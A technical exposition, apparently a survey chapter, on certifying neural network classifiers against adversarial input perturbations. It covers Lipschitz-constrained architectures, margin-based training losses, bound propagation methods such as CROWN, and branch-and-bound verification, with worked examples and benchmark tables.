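Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies both the margins and the Lipschitz constant L by 10, so the certified radius doesn't change. Designers can therefore fix L at any convenient value, and nearly all choose 1. If every layer has Lipschitz constant 1, the whole network does too.

The simplest way to give each layer a Lipschitz constant of 1 is to divide its weight matrix by the matrix's largest singular value. This also shrinks the other singular values. A matrix with singular values 2 and 0.2 ends up with 1 and 0.1, so it shrinks changes in the second direction to a tenth of their length. Later layers with constant 1 cannot lengthen a change that an earlier layer has shrunk. If a typical change keeps 80% of its length in each of ten layers, only 11% of it reaches the scores. The gradient can shrink in the same way as it passes backwards through the network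 during training, which Li, Haque and colleagues call gradient norm attenuation. The network's true slope ends up far below the permitted 1, which makes its margins, and therefore its certificates, small.

An orthogonal matrix avoids this problem. It rotates or reflects its input without changing the length, so all its singular values are 1. The activation function, the nonlinear step between layers, should also preserve length, but ReLU does not because it replaces negative numbers with zero. Singla and Feizi (2021) write in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* that Anil and colleagues combined orthogonal matrices with GroupSort, which preserves length because it only sorts the numbers within small groups.

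Training makes orthogonality hard to maintain, since each step adds a correction to the matrix and the sum is rarely orthogonal. Brau and colleagues sort the remedies by where they act:

- A penalty in the training objective, such as ‖WᵀW − I‖², is zero only for an orthogonal W. It pulls the matrix towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it, so the developer still has to bound the actual constant.
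- A fixed formula can turn an unrestricted matrix θ into an orthogonal one. One such formula is exp(θ − θᵀ), where exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + … For a 2-by-2 matrix, the result is a rotation, and training adjusts its angle. The program has to evaluate the formula for every layer at every training step.
- The optimizer itself can stay on the manifold of orthogonal matrices, the curved surface that they form within the space of all matrices. It removes the part of each correction that points off the surface, then multiplies the old matrix by a small rotation. The product of two orthogonal matrices is again orthogonal.

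Orthogonal layers are harder to train in image networks, which use convolutions. A convolution applies one small filter at every position in the image, and it processes parallel sets of numbers called channels. Li, Haque and colleagues showed that the orthogonal convolutions with a 2-by-2 filter and n channels fall into at least 2(n + 1)² disconnected pieces. Gradient-based training moves in small steps, so it cannot jump from one piece to another. They therefore doubled the number of channels, so that a single connected piece can reproduce all the convolutions their construction can build. Singla and Feizi instead apply the matrix exponential to convolutions and keep only the first few terms of the series.

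Hu, Zou and colleagues redesigned the residual block so that they could use deeper networks. Deep image networks usually rely on these blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. The standard bound on a block's Lipschitz constant is 1 plus the constant of g, which is exact only if a change in x and the resulting change in g(x) point in the same direction. They made g a single convolution, so that x + g(x) is one linear operation whose constant a program can compute directly, and put the activation function after the block. With this design, going from 6 to 18 blocks raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 65.5% to 66.6%. Plain convolutional networks fell from 64.0% at 6 blocks to 59.2% at 12, and training failed at 18.

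It is unclear how much expressive power a multiclass classifier loses by having Lipschitz constant 1. Some designs provably approximate any single-output function with Lipschitz constant 1 as closely as desired, but Brau and colleagues know of no such proof for functions with several outputs, which a multiclass classifier needs.

### Why ordinary attention is not Lipschitz

Transformers, the networks behind most language models and many image models, are built around attention. An attention layer receives a sequence of items, such as words or patches of an image, and replaces each one with a weighted average of all of them. The weights depend on products between items. Changing one item therefore changes both the items being averaged and the weights, and how much the weights change depends on the other items.

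Kim and colleagues prove that the standard form has no Lipschitz constant. In the simplest case each item is a single number and the item of interest, x_i, is 0. All N weights are then equal and the output is the plain average. A small increase in x_i shifts weight towards the items with larger values (or smaller ones, if a is negative), and the output changes at the rate

a · (variance of the items) + 1/N

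where a comes from the layer's learned weights. With a = 1 and the three items 0, s and −s, the rate is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. It grows without limit, so no single constant covers every input.

Pixel values are bounded, and attention has a finite Lipschitz constant over a bounded set of inputs, but this constant depends on the input range. Kim and colleagues propose replacing the dot products in attention with squared distances between items. This version has a finite constant over all inputs, but their ℓ2 bound on it grows roughly as √N · log N, where N is the sequence length, so it weakens as sequences get longer. Hu, Zou and colleagues tried several Lipschitz forms of attention in image networks, and none was competitive with their convolutional design. They suspect that the bounds are loose. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a transformer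 at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Training for larger margins

Knowing the Lipschitz constant does not by itself produce large margins. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, is −log(exp(f_y) / Σ exp(f_k)), where y is the true class during training. This loss falls as the true class's lead grows, but it does not include the size of the lead needed to certify a given radius.

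Tsuzuku and colleagues include the desired radius c in the training loss by adding √2·Lc to the score of every wrong class before computing the cross-entropy. The loss is then low only if the true class would still have the highest score after the worst change in scores that the bound allows for a perturbation of size c. If c is too large, the loss is lowest for a network that gives the same scores for every input.

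On the small network described above, this raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02, more than the 0.97 that the attack needed against the conventional version. The product bound fell from about 40 times the estimated true constant to 1.42 times, so training both tightened the bound considerably and made the network more robust. The method is weaker against ℓ∞ attackers. With 784 pixels, an ℓ2 radius of 1.02 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.036, whereas Wong and Kolter had certified over 94% of the images at 0.1 on the same network, using much more computation.

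A 16-layer network for photographs of house numbers gave a more mixed result. More than half of the test images withstood an attack of size 0.5, compared with 21% for a conventionally trained network, but the radius certified for more than half of the images was only 0.029. A stronger attack might succeed at a smaller size and narrow this gap, but the 17-fold difference suggests that the product bound remained loose in the deeper network.

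Leino and colleagues' GloRo method, which Hu, Zou and colleagues build on, uses the pairwise constants K_yt = ‖w_y − w_t‖ L_h. It adds an artificial class whose score is the largest f_t + εK_yt over all rivals t. The network abstains if this score exceeds f_y. Otherwise, its prediction is certified at ε. Training lowers the artificial score, which at any moment depends on only one rival.

With many classes, training can push one rival down only for another to take its place, which Hu, Zou and colleagues call "whack-a-mole". They found that during the first 100 passes through the training data, the runner-up class changed from one pass to the next for more than 30% of images on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and for about 10% on CIFAR-10, which has 10.

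Their alternative, Efficient Margin Maximization or EMMA, raises the scores of all rivals at once, each by its own amount:

loss = −log ( exp(f_y) / Σ_k exp(f_k + ε_k K_yk) )

The added amount is zero for the true class. For each rival, ε_k is the radius certified against it, (f_y − f_k)/K_yk, clipped to the range [0, ε], where ε is the target radius. A rival that beats the true class gets no addition, so training first focuses on classifying the image correctly. A rival whose radius is positive but below the target gets exactly enough to tie with the true class. Once the radius reaches the target, the addition no longer grows with it.

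In the three-class example, with a target of 1, class 2 already has a radius of 1.006, so its score rises by 0.894, from −0.1 to 0.794. Class 3 has a radius of 0.8, and its score rises by 1.6, from −0.8 to 0.8, level with class 1. Both rivals now contribute almost equally to the loss, which increases from 0.48 to 1.10. The program has to treat ε_k as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the raised score of class 3 would reduce to f_y, and lowering f_3 would not reduce the loss.

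Brau and colleagues describe EMMA as adjusting the margin for the runner-up, but its formula adjusts the margin for every wrong class. Tsuzuku and colleagues had also raised the score of every wrong class, and they noted that their method works with pairwise constants too. EMMA mainly adds a radius that adapts to each wrong class.

In Hu, Zou and colleagues' residual network, switching from a GloRo loss to EMMA raised certified accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 on Tiny-ImageNet. They take the larger gains with more classes as support for the whack-a-mole explanation. In a plain convolutional network, however, the gains were 0.4, 1.0 and 0.8 points, so they did not rise steadily with the number of classes. EMMA also changes both the number of rival classes it penalises and the radius it requires, and the comparison does not separate these two effects.

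### LipNeXt and the effect of scale

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, combined EMMA with training on the manifold of orthogonal matrices and built networks with one and two billion weights. The largest earlier Lipschitz network in their ImageNet comparison had 86 million.

Training on the manifold requires a matrix exponential at every step, which is slow to compute for large matrices. But large networks need small training steps, so the matrix A in the exponential is usually small, and the first few terms of the series are almost exact. LipNeXt uses I + A + A²/2 when the norm of A is below 0.05, adds terms as the norm grows, and computes the full exponential only when the norm is at least 1. Small errors still accumulate, so after each pass through the data LipNeXt replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Every few steps, it also moves the weights halfway back to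 where they were before those steps, which stabilizes training. Leaving out either measure lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 1.6 percentage points.

The design contains no convolutions. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapping around at its edges, preserves length only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign, so they use plain shifts to combine information from neighbouring positions. Each block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one position (a sixteenth in each of four directions), and undoes the mixing. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels, which also preserves length. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 36/255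 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel reduced it to 67.4%, perhaps because the network then loses information about position.

To study scale, they trained networks of different sizes on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and measured certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1. The network in each row of the table has about twice as many weights as the one above it.

| Width, with 32 blocks | Certified accuracy | Number of blocks, with width 2,048 | Certified accuracy |
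|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 22.9% | 8 | 22.4% |
| 1,456 | 24.5% | 16 | 24.7% |
| 2,048 | 26.2% | 32 | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 28.2% | 64 | 26.9% |
| 4,096 | 30.0% | 128 | 26.8% |

Each doubling of the network's size by widening it added between 1.6 and 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth stopped helping after 64 blocks. With the total fixed at a billion weights, 32 blocks worked best, although the other shapes were within 1.4 points of it. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson describe the gains from scale as non-saturating, which fits the results for width better than those for depth.

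On all 1,000 classes, increasing the network size from one to two billion weights raised certified accuracy from 21.1% to 22.4% at radius 1 and from 40.3% to 41.2% at radius 36/255. Each radius had its own separately trained networks. The larger network for radius 1 classified 41.0% of the unaltered images correctly, so a little over half of its correct answers were certified.

Size helped less consistently on small datasets. On CIFAR-10, increasing the network from 64 million to 256 million weights raised certified accuracy from 71.2% to 73.2% at a radius of 36/255 but lowered it from 45.9% to 43.3% at 108/255. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report that certified accuracy falls as they enlarge the network further, which they attribute to overfitting. When they added artificially generated training images, doubling the network from 256 million to 512 million weights raised certified accuracy from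 79.2% to 81.7% at 36/255 and from 54.9% to 55.8% at 108/255.

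## Certifying by propagating bounds through the network

Bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit in the network, for one input x and one ε, whereas a Lipschitz constant reduces a whole layer to one number. Bound propagation needs no special architecture, and researchers use it mostly against ℓ∞ attacks, where Lipschitz bounds tend to be weak.

### Interval bounds

The version that needs the least computation gives every unit an interval. An ℓ∞ ball is already a box, because each input number ranges from x_i − ε to x_i + ε. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) describe a box by its centre μ and half-widths r. A linear layer Wz + b moves the centre to Wμ + b and turns the half-widths into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For ReLU, the program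 applies max(0, z) to both ends of the interval. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

Here is a network small enough to work by hand, with two inputs, two hidden units and three classes:

a_1 = x_1 + x_2, a_2 = x_1 − x_2

h_1 = max(0, a_1), h_2 = max(0, a_2)

f_1 = 2h_1 + 1.2, f_2 = h_1 + h_2, f_3 = h_2

At x = (0.5, 0), both hidden units equal 0.5 and the scores are 2.2, 1 and 0.5. Class 1 leads class 2 by 1.2 and class 3 by 1.7. With ε = 0.5, x_1 ranges from 0 to 1 and x_2 from −0.5 to 0.5. The attacker's best point is (0.5, −0.5), where both margins fall to 0.2. The network is therefore robust, so we can use this example to test which methods can prove it.

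Both a_1 and a_2 range from −0.5 to 1.5, so h_1 and h_2 range from 0 to 1.5. The score intervals are 1.2 to 4.2 for class 1, 0 to 3 for class 2, and 0 to 1.5 for class 3. Subtracting each rival's upper limit from class 1's lower limit gives −1.8 and −0.3. Both are negative, so these bounds don't certify class 1 against either rival. Some of the looseness comes from the hidden layer, where the intervals allow h_1 = 0 together with h_2 = 1.5, although h_2 reaches 1.5 only at (1, −0.5), where h_1 is 0.5. The rest comes from the subtraction and is easy to avoid.

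### Bounding the margin directly

Let e_k be a list of K numbers with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the row e_y − e_t by the scores gives f_y − f_t. Adding a final linear layer with one such row per rival turns the network's K outputs into K − 1 margins. Two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to one, so the program merges the new layer with the old last layer before computing bounds. The merged row for rival t is w_y − w_t, the same weight difference as in the Lipschitz formula for each pair.

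Merging the rows can tighten the bound on the margin. Suppose a single hidden value h lies between 0 and 1, with f_y = h + 0.5 and f_t = h. The score of y ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 and that of t from 0 to 1, so separate bounds give a margin of at least 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The merged row has weight 1 − 1 = 0 on h, so it gives the exact margin, 0.5. Separate bounds fail because they combine the lowest score of y, at h = 0, with the highest score of t, at h = 1, and h cannot take both values at once.

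For interval bounds, the loss from bounding the logits of y and t separately can be computed exactly. Each unit of the last hidden layer whose weights for y and t have the same sign contributes twice the smaller absolute weight times the half-width of the unit's interval. Units whose weights have opposite signs contribute nothing. In the three-class network, h_1 has weights 2 and 1 for classes 1 and 2 and a half-width of 0.75, so merging raises the bound by 1.5, from −1.8 to −0.3. Classes 1 and 3 share no hidden unit, so their bound stays at −0.3.

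Gowal and colleagues prove that the merged bound is never worse than separate score bounds. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) uses separate score bounds in its main formula for the radius against a target and gives the merged row as an improvement in a footnote. Anyone who implements only the main formula will get valid but needlessly small radii.

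Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) note in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* that the final layer can test any linear statement about the scores, which helps with targeted guarantees. A row e_k − e_t tests whether class k stays ahead of t throughout, and a row can also compare t with a weighted average of the other scores. The highest score is never below such an average, so t cannot win if the average stays above f_t. Suppose two classes have scores x and −x, t has a score of −0.5, and x ranges from −1 to 1. Neither class stays ahead of t everywhere, but their average is always 0, which is above −0.5 and so proves the targeted guarantee.

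### Targeted explanations that test separate bounds

Wang and colleagues compute targeted explanations using separate bounds on the scores of class y and the target class t. Their program ranks the input features by how strongly they affect the score of t. It then searches for the longest initial stretch of this ranking that an attacker could alter without making the two score intervals overlap. If the intervals don't overlap, they give a valid pairwise certificate for those features.

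When the intervals overlap, the classifier may or may not be robust. Wang and colleagues, however, write that an empty list "arises exclusively from non-robustness" and treat it as a sign of a fragile decision boundary. In the example with f_y = h + 0.5 and f_t = h, the margin is always 0.5, but their test still fails. A more precise solver would not help, because both intervals are already exact. In the three-class network, even exact score ranges would give a lower bound of 1.2 − 2 = −0.8 on the margin over class 2, although the true margin never falls below 0.2.

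Reducing the outputs to one interval per class therefore shortens the lists and causes some false alarms. The lists averaged 121 features on handwritten digits and 31 on road signs. Wang and colleagues did not run a joint test, so it is unclear how much longer the lists would be with one. Adding one would take little extra work. Their solver represents the reachable outputs as a star set, which keeps the linear relations between the scores, so it could minimise f_y − f_t over that set directly.

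### Replacing each ReLU with two lines

Linear bounds keep some of the relations that intervals lose in the hidden layers, even when the last layer is merged. Suppose a unit's input a lies between l and u, where l < 0 < u, so that the graph of max(0, a) bends at zero. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, replace this graph with the smallest triangle that contains it. The upper side is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the two lower sides are the two pieces of the ReLU itself. A unit whose input cannot change sign needs no approximation, because it acts as a linear function.

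Minimising f_y − f_t over all these triangles is a linear program, which existing solvers handle reliably, but solving one for every image and rival class would take too long. Wong and Kolter instead compute a valid lower bound on the minimum with a single backward pass through a slightly modified network. The pass works back from the margin to the input, in effect replacing each hidden unit with a straight line above or below it.

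In the three-class network, l = −0.5 and u = 1.5 for both units, so the upper line is 0.75a + 0.375. For the lower line Wong and Kolter use the same slope, 0.75a. The margin over class 2 is h_1 − h_2 + 1.2. Here h_1 has a positive weight, so the program substitutes its lower line, and h_2 has a negative weight, so it substitutes the upper line:

0.75(x_1 + x_2) − 0.75(x_1 − x_2) − 0.375 + 1.2 = 1.5x_2 + 0.825

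The smallest value is 0.075, at x_2 = −0.5, which certifies class 1 against class 2. The two occurrences of x_1 cancelled, which could not happen with intervals. The last step is the same calculation as for a linear classifier, so it also works for ℓ2 and other norms. For class 3 the margin is 2h_1 − h_2 + 1.2, and the same lines give the lower bound 0.75x_1 + 2.25x_2 + 0.825. Its minimum is −0.3, no better than the interval bound.

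### Choosing the slope for each rival

Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on the ReLU. CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses a slope of 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. CROWN also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh, because it needs only one line above the function and one below. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, CROWN's average certified ℓ∞ radius was 0.0017, less than half of one brightness step. This was 26% larger than the radius from Fast-Lin, an earlier method whose upper and lower lines are parallel. Zhang and colleagues picked a random target class for each image, so these are pairwise radii, and the untargeted radii cannot be larger.

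The area is just a stand-in for the margin, and in the three-class network CROWN's rule makes both bounds worse:

| Method | Lower bound on margin over class 2 | Lower bound on margin over class 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, separate scores | −1.8 | −0.3 |
| Intervals, margin layer | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Lines, lower slope 1 (CROWN's rule) | −0.05 | −0.55 |
| Lines, lower slope 0.75 (Wong and Kolter) | 0.075 | −0.3 |
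| Lines, lower slope 0.375 | −0.113 | 0.075 |
| Exact minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A slope between 0.6 and 0.9 certifies class 1 against class 2, and a slope between 0.3 and 0.45 certifies it against class 3. No single slope does both, so a program that uses one slope for all rivals cannot prove this network robust. A program that chooses a separate slope for each rival can.

Later versions of CROWN choose the slopes by optimisation. Ferrari and colleagues adjust every slope by gradient ascent to raise the bound on the margin. Every intermediate setting gives a valid bound, so the program can stop as soon as the bound turns positive. With the same limits on the hidden units, no choice of slopes can give a higher bound than the exact solution of Wong and Kolter's linear program, which is 0.075 for both rivals in the example.

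### What rivals can share

The limits l and u for the hidden units depend on the input and ε but not on the rival class, so a program can compute them once per image and reuse them for all K − 1 margins. Each rival then requires only its own row and one backward pass, and programs run these passes as a batch.

Most of the computation usually goes into the limits on hidden units, which all the margins share. To get good limits for a hidden unit, the program has to run the same backward procedure from that unit. It must work layer by layer, because each layer's lines depend on the limits for earlier layers. Zhang and colleagues put the total on the order of m²n³ operations for m layers of n units. If passing one row back through k layers takes kn² multiplications, the nine margins of a ten-class network with four layers of 1,024 units add less than 1% to the multiplications needed for the hidden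 limits. With 1,000 classes, the margins add more than half. Wong and Kolter call computing the hidden limits the poorest-scaling part of their method, since it requires one pass for every input number and one for every hidden unit whose sign is undecided.

The bounds widen as ε grows, so finding a radius requires repeating the computation for several values of ε. An untargeted radius takes one search, which checks every margin at each step. Separate pairwise radii take one search per rival class, but these searches can share the hidden-layer bounds computed at a given ε.

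Optimising the slopes means that less can be shared between rivals. The slopes used to bound the margin differ by rival, as in the example. The limits of every hidden unit also depend on slopes in earlier layers, and if the program tunes these to raise one rival's margin, the limits become specific to that rival too. Even without rival-specific limits, a full set of slopes for every hidden unit takes a lot of memory, so Ferrari and colleagues use one set for all units in a layer, with separate versions for upper and lower limits.

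Optimising the bound separately for each rival class is worthwhile when the quickly computed bound on the margin is slightly below zero. A rival whose margin is already provably positive needs no further work, and optimisation cannot help if some allowed input makes the rival win. Ferrari and colleagues check for such an input by running the network on the one where the linear bound is lowest. If the true margin there is negative, that input is a counterexample, and no bound can prove robustness. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) use the same principle to save work across images in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. They try interval bounds first, then a mixture of interval and linear bounds, and use CROWN only where both have failed.

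### Constraints on several units at once

The gap between 0.075 and 0.2 remains because each triangle constrains only one unit. At the attacker's best point, (0.5, −0.5), h_2 is 1, but its triangle allows values up to 1.125. A constraint linking both units closes the gap. Since a_2 − a_1 = −2x_2, a_2 never exceeds a_1 by more than 1, so h_2 never exceeds h_1 by more than 1. Adding the constraint h_2 ≤ h_1 + 1 gives the exact minimum of 0.2 for both rivals.

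Ferrari and colleagues add many such constraints and tune each constraint's weight together with the slopes. Finding constraints for every group of units takes a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, generate them only for a few units where the lines seem loosest. On digit-recognition networks, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more problems with this addition and took 17% less time.

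Semidefinite relaxations link every pair of units. The conditions h ≥ 0, h ≥ a and h(h − a) = 0 exactly define the output h of a ReLU with input a. The relaxation treats each product of two units as a new variable and requires only that the matrix of these products be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of true products is. With 1,000 units, the matrix has about 500,000 distinct entries. The objective depends on the rival class, so an untargeted guarantee requires solving K − 1 of these large problems for every image.

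Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang reduced the computation needed by bounding how fast each margin can change over all inputs. This takes one computation per ordered pair of classes, or 90 for ten classes, and the results apply to every image. Their method works only for networks with one hidden layer. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, it guaranteed an error rate of at most 35%, while Wong and Kolter's method guaranteed at most 5.8% with a deeper network. On networks small enough for both methods, Wong and Kolter's training gave a lower guaranteed error but more mistakes on unaltered digits.

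### Training on the worst-case scores

Bounds like these are too loose to certify many inputs on a conventionally trained network. Wong and Kolter could not certify any MNIST image at ε = 0.1 on such a network, so they train the network to minimize a loss computed from the bounds.

Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between scores, so one can set the true class's score to 0 and give each rival t the score −m_t, where m_t is the lower bound on its margin. These K numbers form a worst-case score vector, and the loss becomes

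log(1 + Σ exp(−m_t))

with the sum over all rivals. No input in the ball can have a higher cross-entropy, because no true margin is smaller than its bound. The bound can be pessimistic even if every m_t is exact, since different rivals may reach their smallest margins at different inputs. If the loss is below log 2, about 0.69, every m_t is positive and the training image is certified.

In the three-class network, the loss is 0.39 at the unaltered input and 0.97 in the true worst case. Interval bounds give a worst-case loss of 1.31 with the margin layer and 2.13 with separate scores. Most of the excess in the second figure comes from class 2, so training on it would penalize class 2 heavily even though it is no closer a rival than class 3. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, weight each rival class's term in the loss by how harmful that confusion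 would be.

After training on this loss, Wong and Kolter's MNIST network had a guaranteed error rate of at most 5.82%, while the strongest attack they tried caused an error rate of 4.11%, so the bounds had become nearly tight for this network. Training took five hours, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

### Why loose bounds train better

Gowal and colleagues replaced the linear bounds with intervals during training. Their guaranteed error rate on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 was 68.0%, compared with 78.2% for the best earlier single network. Training was unstable unless they introduced the bounds gradually, starting with ε = 0 and the ordinary loss, then raising ε and the weight on the worst-case loss.

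Interval bounds are much looser than linear bounds on an arbitrary network, but training can change the network so that the interval bounds become tighter. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites two findings that help explain the result. Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter relaxations make the loss less continuous and harder to minimise. Mao and colleagues found that training with interval bounds, unlike training with other bounds, brings the computed ranges closer to the true ones. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) cites a proof that networks certifiable with intervals can universally approximate other functions, but also cites work showing that interval certification has fundamental limits.

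Training with interval bounds lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Interval widths tend to grow from layer to layer, and training keeps them small by restricting the network more than robustness requires. One remedy is CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden units and linear bounds, computed in a backward pass, for the margins. The backward pass takes more computation as the number of classes grows, because each margin needs its own row. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) removes this dependence with loss fusion, which treats the cross-entropy as the last part of the network and bounds that single number instead of each margin. This makes training practical for datasets with many classes.

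### The best current training methods

The strongest recent methods combine interval bounds with adversarial training:

- SABR attacks the image, draws a box smaller than the full ball around the adversarial input it finds, and propagates intervals only for that box.
- MTL-IBP adds the interval loss for the full ball to the ordinary loss at an adversarial input, with a weight α on the interval loss and 1 − α on the other.
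- AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, keeps the interval loss but changes the adversarial part. The network learns to give, on attacked images, the class probabilities that an adversarially trained teacher gives on the unaltered ones.

These training losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust. The developer has to certify the finished network with a separate verifier. When the verifier's bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases.

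Melis and colleagues compare AD-CERT with published results, including those of CC-DIST, De Palma's method in which a network imitates a teacher's internal features. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered images, then certified accuracy, both in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
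| SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| CC-DIST | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 43.8 / 27.9 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
| SortNet | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 | 25.7 / 18.2 |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy among the ReLU networks in every column, but it leads CC-DIST by at most half a percentage point, and CC-DIST classifies more unaltered images correctly. When Melis and colleagues trained both with the same teacher and settings, CC-DIST's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 59.8%, compared with its published 64.6%. They acknowledge that more tuning might recover some of the difference.

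Tuning strongly affects this comparison. Kaulen and colleagues systematically tuned four older methods and improved MTL-IBP's ordinary and certified accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet by about 2% each, which is more than AD-CERT's lead over it in certified accuracy in the table. At the smaller ε values, SABR was the best choice for users who prioritize ordinary accuracy, and MTL-IBP for those who prioritize certified accuracy.

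At ε = 8/255 the newer methods have gained very little. Kaulen and colleagues found that training with intervals alone, or with CROWN-IBP, still gave some of the best combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy. SortNet, a network with Lipschitz constant 1, has a certified accuracy about five percentage points higher than any of the ReLU networks at this ε.

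## Settling undecided cases by exhaustive search

Bound propagation leaves a case undecided when the lower bound on a margin is negative but no known input gives the rival class a higher score. A complete method settles such cases by splitting the problem into smaller ones with tighter bounds until it has proved every part or found a counterexample.

### Branch and bound

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that several earlier complete methods, including Reluplex, are versions of one algorithm. To decide whether class y stays ahead of a rival t, it works as follows:

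1. Compute a lower bound on the margin f_y − f_t over the ball. If it is positive, stop with a proof.
2. Run the network on a promising input, such as the one where the bound is lowest. If t scores at least as high as y there, stop with a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, pick a ReLU whose input a can still have either sign, and create two subproblems. In one, a ≥ 0 and the unit's output h equals a. In the other, a ≤ 0 and h is 0.
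4. Compute bounds for both subproblems. Drop any with a positive bound and split the rest again. When none are left, the pairwise certificate holds.

In the three-class network from the previous section, with ε = 0.5, CROWN's rule gave a lower bound of −0.55 on the margin over class 3, which is 2h_1 − h_2 + 1.2. The true minimum is 0.2. Suppose the program splits the first hidden unit. Where a_1 ≥ 0, h_1 equals a_1, and the upper line for h_2 gives

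2(x_1 + x_2) − 0.75(x_1 − x_2) − 0.375 + 1.2 = 1.25x_1 + 2.75x_2 + 0.825

Over the whole box this still falls to −0.55, at (0, −0.5). But a_1 is negative there, so that point belongs to the other subproblem. To exclude such points, the program subtracts βa_1 for some β ≥ 0. Since a_1 is never negative in the current subproblem, the subtraction can only lower the expression there, and the minimum over the box remains a valid bound. With β = 1.25 the expression becomes 1.5x_2 + 0.825, which is at least 0.075. In the other subproblem h_1 is 0, and adding 0.75a_1 gives the same bound of 0.075. Both bounds are positive, so class 1 beats class 3 throughout the ball. The same split also raises the bound for class 2 from −0.05 to 0.075. Ferrari and colleagues tune β and the slopes together by gradient ascent.

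If ε were 0.7, the search would end with a counterexample. The input (0.7, −0.7) gives scores of 1.2, 1.4 and 1.4, so class 1 no longer has the highest score.

The choice of unit affects how many splits are needed. If the program had split the second unit and kept CROWN's slope for the first, one of the two subproblems would have had a bound of −0.3 for class 3 and needed another split. Programs therefore estimate how much each possible split would raise the bound. Ferrari and colleagues also adjust this estimate for the computing time the split would require. Some programs split the range of an input number instead of a ReLU, which works well with five inputs but poorly with the thousands in an image.

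Each split fixes one unit, so the search must end. Once every unit is fixed, the network is linear within the subproblem and a linear program finds the exact minimum. But n undecided units allow up to 2ⁿ subproblems, which is about a million for n = 20. Smooth activation functions such as tanh never become linear, however often a program splits them, so the method is not complete for networks that use them.

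### The mixed-integer formulation

A general-purpose solver can do the same search if the user writes the network as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Bunel and colleagues describe the encoding that Tjeng and colleagues used. Each undecided ReLU gets a variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints, where l and u are the limits on its input a:

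h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ a − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, the first and third constraints force h to be 0. If δ = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal a. When the solver temporarily allows δ to be any number between 0 and 1, the four constraints describe exactly the triangle that Wong and Kolter use. The solver then branches on the δ variables. Closer limits l and u make the triangles smaller, so it helps to compute good limits by bound propagation first.

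This formulation suits the targeted guarantee, which pairwise certificates can prove only in part. The user adds the K − 1 linear constraints f_t ≥ f_k that define a counterexample, and the guarantee holds if the solver shows that no input satisfies them all.

### One query or K − 1 queries

For the untargeted guarantee, the user can check each rival separately or check once whether any rival can win. For the single check, Bunel and colleagues add layers to the network that compute the largest of the differences f_t − f_y. The guarantee holds if this maximum is always negative. Since max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a), the extra layers need K − 2 more ReLUs, or 41 for the 43 road-sign classes. A program can also run a single search without these layers, computing a lower bound on every margin f_y − f_t in each subproblem and dropping a rival from that part of the search once its bound is positive.

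Whether a joint search or separate searches are faster depends on whether the rivals need the same splits. Suppose two rivals remain and each needs three units split, which gives eight final subproblems per rival. If both need the same three units, a joint search ends with eight subproblems and computes the hidden-unit limits once for each, while two separate searches end with 16 in total. If they need different units, separate searches still end with 16, but the joint search can end with 64, because each of the eight subproblems that settle the first rival may have to be split into eight for the second.

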